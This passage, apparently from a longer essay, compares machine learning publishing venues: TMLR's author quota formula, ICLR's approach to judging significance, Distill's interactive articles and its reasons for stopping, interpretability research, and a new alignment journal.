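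The latest version of the acceptance criteria instead says that a paper written by AI with little or no human involvement is unlikely to satisfy the second question, "at least with current AI systems", and that human readers must be able to follow the paper. Neither provision bans fully AI-generated papers. One with a well-supported and interesting result would pass both questions as they stand, and there will be more such papers as models improve. The criteria give reviewers a reason to reject papers that lack substance, but someone still has to read them to find out which ones do.

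TMLR is poorly equipped to handle a large number of such papers. ICLR's organizers can reject a correct paper for being pointless. TMLR has promised to be lenient about importance and strict about evidence, and evidence takes longer to check. Its founders anticipated part of the problem, writing in 2022 that they would watch for authors with many submissions in case individual limits became necessary.

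### The author quota

Nihar Shah, one of TMLR's current editors-in-chief, proposed the limit that TMLR has since adopted. He also worked on the study of stolen reviewer identities. In *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, Shah (2026) objects to rules like ICLR's cap of 20, which count a paper equally against each co-author's limit, however many co-authors there are. A paper takes three reviewers whether it has one author or nine, so a solo paper uses more reviewing per author.

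Under Shah's rule, each author has a yearly budget, and each paper uses up part of each of its authors' budgets. *An analysis of AI generated content at the mechanistic…*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes TMLR's settings as N_1 = 2 and N_9 = 9, so someone who only writes alone may submit two papers per calendar year, and someone whose papers all have nine authors may submit nine. Active reviewers and action editors get twice as much, which is a sensible incentive for a journal that is short of responsive reviewers.

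A formula covers the team sizes in between. The budget is 2, and a paper with *a* authors costs each of them

1 / H(a, p), where H(a, p) = 1 + 1/2^p + 1/3^p + … + 1/a^p.

The exponent *p* controls how quickly the amount a paper counts against each author's budget falls as the team grows. At *p* = 0 the sum is *a*, so a paper with nine authors would count as a ninth of a paper for each of them. At *p* = 1 the sum is the ordinary harmonic number, about 2.83 for nine authors. TMLR chose *p* so that nine papers with nine authors each would use up a budget of 2. Each paper must then count as 2/9, so H(9, p) must equal 4.5, which makes *p* about 0.54.

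The table shows the result for someone whose papers all have the same number of authors. The last two columns use a standard model of scientific credit, in which the lead author of a paper with *a* authors gets a share of 1 / H(a, 1) and the others get progressively less.

| Authors per paper | Cost to each author | Papers per year | Lead author's credit per paper | Lead author's total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
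| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 3 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 6 | 0.44 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 9 | 0.35 | 3.2 |

The last column shows a weakness: researchers can earn more credit by listing coauthors who did nothing. A researcher who writes alone can earn 2 units of credit a year. If the same researcher lists eight such coauthors on every paper, the credit for each paper drops to 0.35, but the quota now allows nine papers, so the total rises to about 3.2. This works because, with *p* below 1, adding authors reduces the quota each paper uses faster than it reduces the lead author's credit. With *p* = 1 both would shrink at the same rate, and a quota of two units could never yield more than two units of credit.

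Shah acknowledges this and presents the choice of *p* as a trade-off. The setting that resists padding would have limited members of nine-author teams to five papers a year, which TMLR evidently thought too harsh on large groups.

In practice the weakness is probably less serious than it looks in the table. Each paper also counts against the budgets of the eight extra people, and if they put their names on all nine papers they have no budget left for their own. Nine real researchers who each wrote alone could have submitted 18 papers between them, so the scheme hurts them more than it burdens TMLR's reviewers. It works much better with co-authors who would never have submitted anything, or who don't exist. TMLR requires every author to have an active OpenReview profile, but the people who invented reviewers also obtained active profiles for them.

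The submission limit also restricts honest small teams. A supervisor who writes one paper with each doctoral student can submit only three a year, or six after joining TMLR's reviewers. If one of those students has a negative result about an interpretability method, the supervisor may have to choose between submitting it and submitting another project, and might well favor work more likely to earn a certification.

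### Is importance worth guessing?

ICLR's organizers defend the opposite approach. In the post explaining their 2027 rules, they say the most important function of review is to help researchers "separate signal from noise". There is far more machine learning research than anyone can read, so someone has to pick out what deserves wide attention. They add that journalists, officials and employers can't assess the research themselves and use publication as a rough sign of quality. They accept that significance is "entirely subjective", but think a research community is defined by its shared taste in problems.

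TMLR's criteria describe judgements of significance and potential impact as relatively speculative, and its editors want room for topics that mainstream venues don't yet accept but that may matter later. If reviewers select papers according to current taste, the field will be slow to notice when that taste is wrong. Negative results are especially hard to publish this way because reviewers rarely find them exciting, and other researchers then waste months on methods that someone already knows don't work.

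The two sides disagree less than this suggests. ICLR's organizers concede that the true impact of research often becomes visible only after years, and TMLR singles out some papers with certifications. They disagree about whether reviewers should reject a sound paper because they doubt it will have much impact.

On that narrower question TMLR seems to have the better argument, partly because reviewers are scarce. Reviewers have to read a paper before they can call it unimportant, so rejecting it saves them no work, and the authors usually send it to the next conference, where three more people read it. If a paper had a one-in-four chance of acceptance each time and its authors never gave up, it would need twelve reviews on average, over four rounds. At TMLR's 69% acceptance rate it would need between four and five. The difference is large, though these numbers are crude, since weak papers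 fail repeatedly and many authors give up.

ICLR is right that readers need help choosing what to read, but TMLR has so far needed to give them little, because a specialist can skim the titles of the 900 papers it publishes a year. If TMLR received as many submissions as NeurIPS and accepted them at its current rate, it would publish more than 10,000 papers a year. Most readers would then look only at papers with certifications, and authors would compete for certifications instead of acceptance.

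## Distill and the interactive article

arXiv, OpenReview and TMLR mostly leave presentation to authors, who mostly produce PDFs. Distill published its articles as web pages, often with diagrams that readers could operate. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, then at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, launched it in March 2017 and edited it with other volunteers.

### Explanation as a research contribution

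The founders blamed the PDF and the academic credit system for the shortage of good explanations. A PDF can't hold a diagram that responds to the reader. Researchers who made interactive work often got no credit for it unless they also wrote what Distill called a "proxy paper", a conventional article that others could cite. Distill offered them a real journal instead. Nielsen (2017), a member of its steering committee, wrote in *Distill*, a launch announcement, that the journal had the usual scholarly registrations and that its articles would appear in Google Scholar.

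In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) argue that explaining an idea well can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it. They call explanatory work left undone "research debt". If an author spends effort *a* explaining an idea once and each of *N* readers spends effort *b* understanding it, the total is *a* + *bN*, so extra work by the author can save the field a great deal of effort.

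Distill told authors that an article often took more than 100 hours to write and illustrate, and that tens of thousands of people would read it. An article with 20,000 readers saves them 100 hours in total if each saves 18 seconds, while one with 50 readers would have to save each of them two hours. That much work is therefore easy to justify for ideas that many people need to learn, but hard to justify for the typical paper.

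### An article with sliders

Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017) is about a method for training models. Ordinary gradient descent repeatedly changes a model's parameters *w* in the direction that reduces the error *f* fastest. Momentum adds a memory *z* of earlier steps:

z ← βz + ∇f(w), then w ← w − αz.

The step size α sets how far each step goes, and β sets how much of the previous movement carries over. The reader drags a slider for each and sees how the path towards the minimum changes. With β at zero, the method is plain gradient descent, which moves slowly. With β near one, the path overshoots and oscillates, and if α is too large, the path never settles.

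Goh explains this using a bowl-shaped error surface, where the error splits into independent components. At every step, gradient descent multiplies each component by 1 − αλ, where α is the step size and λ is the component's curvature, so a component shrinks only if αλ is between 0 and 2. One diagram shows three components, with curvatures of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and has a slider for their shared step size. Above a step size of 2, the steepest component grows without limit, but just below 2, the flattest still shrinks by only about 2% per step.

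Momentum raises the limit on αλ from 2 to 2 + 2β and also converges much faster. If κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, the best possible factor for shrinking the error per step is (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) for gradient descent and (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) for momentum. In Goh's example κ is 100, so the factors are about 0.98 and 0.82. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes roughly 350 steps without momentum and a few dozen with it.

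The sliders let readers guess what a setting will do and find out at once, while a PDF could print the same formulas with pictures of only a few settings. Distill's editors could point to many readers and friendly comments, but these are better evidence that people enjoyed the articles than that they learned more from them.

### How Distill reviewed articles

Distill required an article to advance the research community's dialogue significantly, communicate outstandingly well, and show scientific integrity, which included being open about weaknesses. It therefore did all four jobs of publishing, and it warned authors that it would reject good articles. TMLR, which came later, does not ask for significance, and neither TMLR nor ICLR asks for outstanding communication.

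Authors put the article in a repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. An editor took one to four weeks to decide whether it suited the journal, and peer review took another one to three months. Reviewers raised their objections as GitHub "issues", comment threads attached to the repository. When Distill published the article, it made the repository public, including the reviews. If Distill rejected the article, the authors decided whether to make the reviews public. Unlike on arXiv, readers could open new issues after publication, and Distill might display a serious one in the article's margin if the author didn't deal with it.

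Distill also refused to publish work substantially similar to something published elsewhere, and it was wary even of informal publication. It did not want its articles to be seen as the "accompanying blog post" to an arXiv paper, because institutions would then credit the paper and ignore the article. This caution made sense for a journal trying to win respect for a new format, but it meant asking authors to give up the speed of arXiv in a field that depends on it.

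### Looking inside neural networks

Much of Distill's best-known work was on interpretability. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) investigated what individual neurons in an image classifier respond to. They started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted the image to make a chosen neuron fire more. On its own, this produces patterns that excite the neuron but look like nonsense, so they added constraints, such as shifting or rotating the image slightly before each step. Google Research (2017) summarized the result in a post also titled *Feature Visualization*: early layers detect edges, and later ones detect textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

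A single image could still be misleading. One neuron seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads, but when the researchers generated several different images for it, they found that it mostly responded to fur. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars. Olah and his co-authors suggested that single neurons might be the wrong units for understanding a network.

The Circuits thread, which began in March 2020, set out to study all of InceptionV1, a network of about 10,000 neurons. Distill invited short articles on small groups of neurons, along with critical comments, and contributors organized the work in an open chat channel. The thread's earlier authors decided which articles to add, and an uninvolved editor settled disagreements. This process was looser than Distill's normal review, and Distill labelled the thread early-stage research.

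In the opening article, *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three deliberately speculative claims: networks consist of understandable features, the connections between features form understandable circuits, and similar features and circuits appear in different models. They gave seven kinds of evidence that certain neurons detect curves. For the most convincing, they set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, following their own explanation, and it behaved much like the original. They admitted that "polysemantic" neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, were a major obstacle. For example, if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the connection between them could represent 25 relationships.

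Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They found a neuron that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him, and images of the word "spider". CLIP was also easy to fool because it can read text in images. When the researchers wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, the model classified it as an iPod with 95.5% confidence.

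The format suited this research because the evidence consists of thousands of pictures, and a sceptic will suspect the researchers of choosing the best ones. In the CLIP article, a reader can click on a neuron and see the images that activate it most. The researchers still chose which neurons to display, so a sceptic should find the sample reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* more convincing. The researchers checked 50 neurons from one layer and judged 76% of them interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%.

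Interpretability researchers have since moved from neurons to features spread across many neurons, and from image models to language models. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of articles by a team at the AI company Anthropic, records the main steps. In 2023 the team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates mixed signals into cleaner features, on a very small language model. It did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and in 2025 it traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to a single prompt, step by step. By July 2026 the team had written that Claude can report on and reason with a small set of its internal representations. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) describes CLIP models as still vulnerable to text inserted into images.

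### Reviewing one paper in public

In May 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues posted a paper on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier get them wrong. The paper argued that classifiers made these errors because they were picking up real patterns that people can't see, while most researchers regarded the errors as bugs. Ilyas and colleagues altered images until a model misclassified them, labelled each one with the model's wrong answer, and trained a new model on them. The new model did well on ordinary images, so the alterations must have contained useful information.

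Distill invited other researchers to respond and published six comments with the authors' replies (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*). Some respondents spent weeks on their responses. Goh and Preetum Nakkiran had both been sceptical, but each independently reimplemented the main experiment and found that it worked. Nakkiran then constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern (2019, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*). The original authors accepted the construction but thought it fitted their account, since a new model also learned nothing from these examples. The exchange left readers with the more precise claim that some adversarial examples come from real patterns and others are just bugs.

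This is far more checking than three conference reviewers normally do, and Distill did it for a paper that was already on arXiv. But it can't be routine, because hardly any of the papers arXiv receives in a month could attract six such respondents. This paper was famous, its authors had released their code and data, and each respondent got a citable publication.

### Why the editors stopped

On 2 July 2021 the editors announced a one-year hiatus, which later became indefinite. Distill (2021) gives their reasons in unusual detail.

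Distill's editors no longer believed that a journal's approval changed how institutions treated unusual work. In their experience, open-minded institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and conservative ones ignored it even in Distill. This was an impression they hadn't measured, and four years is a short time to change how universities hire. It still carries some weight, because the editors had every reason to want the opposite to be true.

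They also concluded that interactive articles were scarce because they took enormous effort and few people had both the scientific and design skills to make them, not because there were too few venues. Language models can now write much of the code for an interactive diagram, which has presumably made that part of the work easier, but someone who understands the result still has to decide what a reader should be able to change.

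Most of the editors' work was mentoring. They spent more than 50 hours improving the diagrams and prose of some early articles, and then had to decide whether to accept work by the authors they had been helping. Some authors offered them co-authorship, which the editors thought was a healthy way to reward so much work. But an editor who became a co-author could no longer judge the article independently.

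The editors' own articles caused another conflict. Few people made interactive articles, and several of those who did were editors, so critics accused Distill of promoting its own staff. Editors couldn't handle articles they had written, but the suspicion remained. Distill held back several editors' articles that it believed readers would have valued.

Several volunteers burned out, which the editors blamed on conflicting goals and on standards that nobody could meet alongside a job. Reviews became slower. The editors worried that running Distill half-heartedly would discourage someone else from starting something better, so they preferred to leave it as it was.

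### Should most papers be self-published?

The editors later argued that most papers are best self-published, either on their own websites or on something like an arXiv for web pages. They count posting on arXiv as self-publication, so in that sense most machine learning papers are already self-published. The dispute is about whether a venue should also review them.

The mentoring, the accusations of favouritism and the burnout at Distill don't settle this question, but they are good reasons not to run a journal whose volunteer editors redesign the articles they judge. TMLR avoids most of these problems by asking editors only to judge papers.

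More generally, the editors doubt that peer review at journals achieves its aims well enough to be worthwhile. They accept that it can stop false or unrepeatable results, save readers time, give junior researchers feedback they can't get elsewhere, and make rival groups answer each other's criticisms. They also accept that double-blind review may make publishing fairer. But they argue that most papers have only a handful of readers, who are the same specialists a journal would ask to review them. Authors also get faster and more useful comments by asking colleagues before they publish, because the authors want to move quickly and the colleagues want to help someone they know.

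That last condition is the weak point, because informal review works very well for people whose colleagues are experts, as the editors' were, but much less well for a student without such contacts. Few people are likely to visit that student's website, either. Authors can also ignore a friend's objections without readers ever learning of them.

The editors' suggestion to concentrate review on controversial and important papers is more convincing, since their adversarial-examples discussion showed how much work reviewers will do for a paper they care about. That approach would still miss a mistaken paper that only a few dozen people build on. Self-publication seems a good choice for an established group with an unusual format, but a poor replacement for review in general.

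### What replaced Distill

Olah and others at Anthropic began self-publishing their work in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* in December 2021, crediting Distill's Circuits thread as the inspiration. *Transformer Circuits*, a forum post welcoming the launch, praises the YouTube videos that came with the first paper. The team can publish work at any stage of completion. It introduces the June 2026 instalment of *Circuits Updates* by asking readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and names the colleague who edited it.

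Outsiders have checked some of this work without a journal asking them to. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built its own version of the simplified stand-in model that circuit tracing uses and reported results consistent with Anthropic's in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*. Neuronpedia, an open collection of interpretability tools, announced a circuit tracer in June 2025 along with its first collaboration with Anthropic. But people outside Anthropic can't inspect Claude's weights, so they can test the method but not most of the findings about Claude. They also have more reason to replicate a leading laboratory's work than an unknown researcher's.

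ICLR's blog post track kept the web format and added review. Authors start from a template with a layout named "distill", which can include interactive figures. They submit the post through GitHub, software turns it into a live web page, and reviewers post their reviews of the page on OpenReview. A determined reviewer could find the author's name in the GitHub history. ICLR asks reviewers not to look, and points out that reviewing a paper already on arXiv is no more anonymous.

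TMLR's founders were considering interactive submissions when they opened the journal in 2022, according to Hadsell and colleagues. TMLR was still testing the format internally in 2024 and announced it on 25 November 2025 under the name Beyond PDF. Authors can submit a web page with videos and interactive figures instead of a PDF. TMLR doesn't offer Distill's 50 hours of help, so its editors should avoid the burnout seen at Distill, but authors must find the skills themselves. If Distill's editors were right about what limits interactive articles, few authors will use the format.

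arXiv has changed less. Since 18 December 2023 it has converted new LaTeX papers into web pages as well as PDFs, according to the announcement reprinted in beSpacific's *Accessibility update*. It did this for readers with disabilities, for whom PDFs are often hard to use. It is gradually converting older papers as well, though *HTML as an accessible format for papers*, arXiv's own page on the project, warns that some conversions fail. The web version reproduces what the author put in the LaTeX file, so it makes papers easier to read but doesn't give them sliders.

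### A new journal for alignment

The founders of the Alignment Journal reached the opposite conclusion to Distill's editors. Their journal covers AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In *An Alignment Journal*, they call peer review a "crucial public good" and say they plan to pay reviewers and have them write an abstract that tells readers what to make of the paper. Reviewers stay anonymous during a confidential discussion, and the journal names them by default if it accepts the paper.

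Alignment Journal also has a staff, which Distill lacked. Two managing editors and heads of software and operations support a board of eight senior editors, with philanthropic funding for the first year. Every submission must already be on arXiv or a similar server under the authors' names, so authors can't be anonymous. Distill saw preprints as rivals for credit, but the new journal relies on arXiv for distribution and concentrates on checking and selecting papers.

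It judges papers on correctness, insight and value. To meet the value criterion, a paper should be the most useful thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now, a much higher bar than TMLR's. The editors will reject interpretability papers without review if they only report what researchers found in a model and make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. Several articles in Distill's Circuits thread would probably have failed that test. The journal began by inviting selected authors and planned to open to everyone in October 2026, so its ideas about paying and naming reviewers are largely untested.

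### The negative result as a web page

An interactive article would suit the student whose interpretability method fails on new models. Readers could choose a model and an input and see where the method's explanation differs from what the model does. This would address the suspicion that the student picked unlucky examples, but it would not show that the student implemented the method correctly, because the page would run the student's own code.

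Distill might have accepted such an article as a critical comment in the Circuits thread, but a full article would have had to advance the field's discussion significantly. Today the student could submit it to TMLR as a web page. The Alignment Journal says it wants more negative results, including refutations of published ones, but it asks for a claim that would still matter if any particular model disappeared. An argument about why methods of that kind must fail on some models might qualify, but a report that the method fails on these four models wouldn't.

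The student could also copy Distill's template, which is still free, and publish the page the same day. The student would then have to write to the method's inventors, who might not reply.
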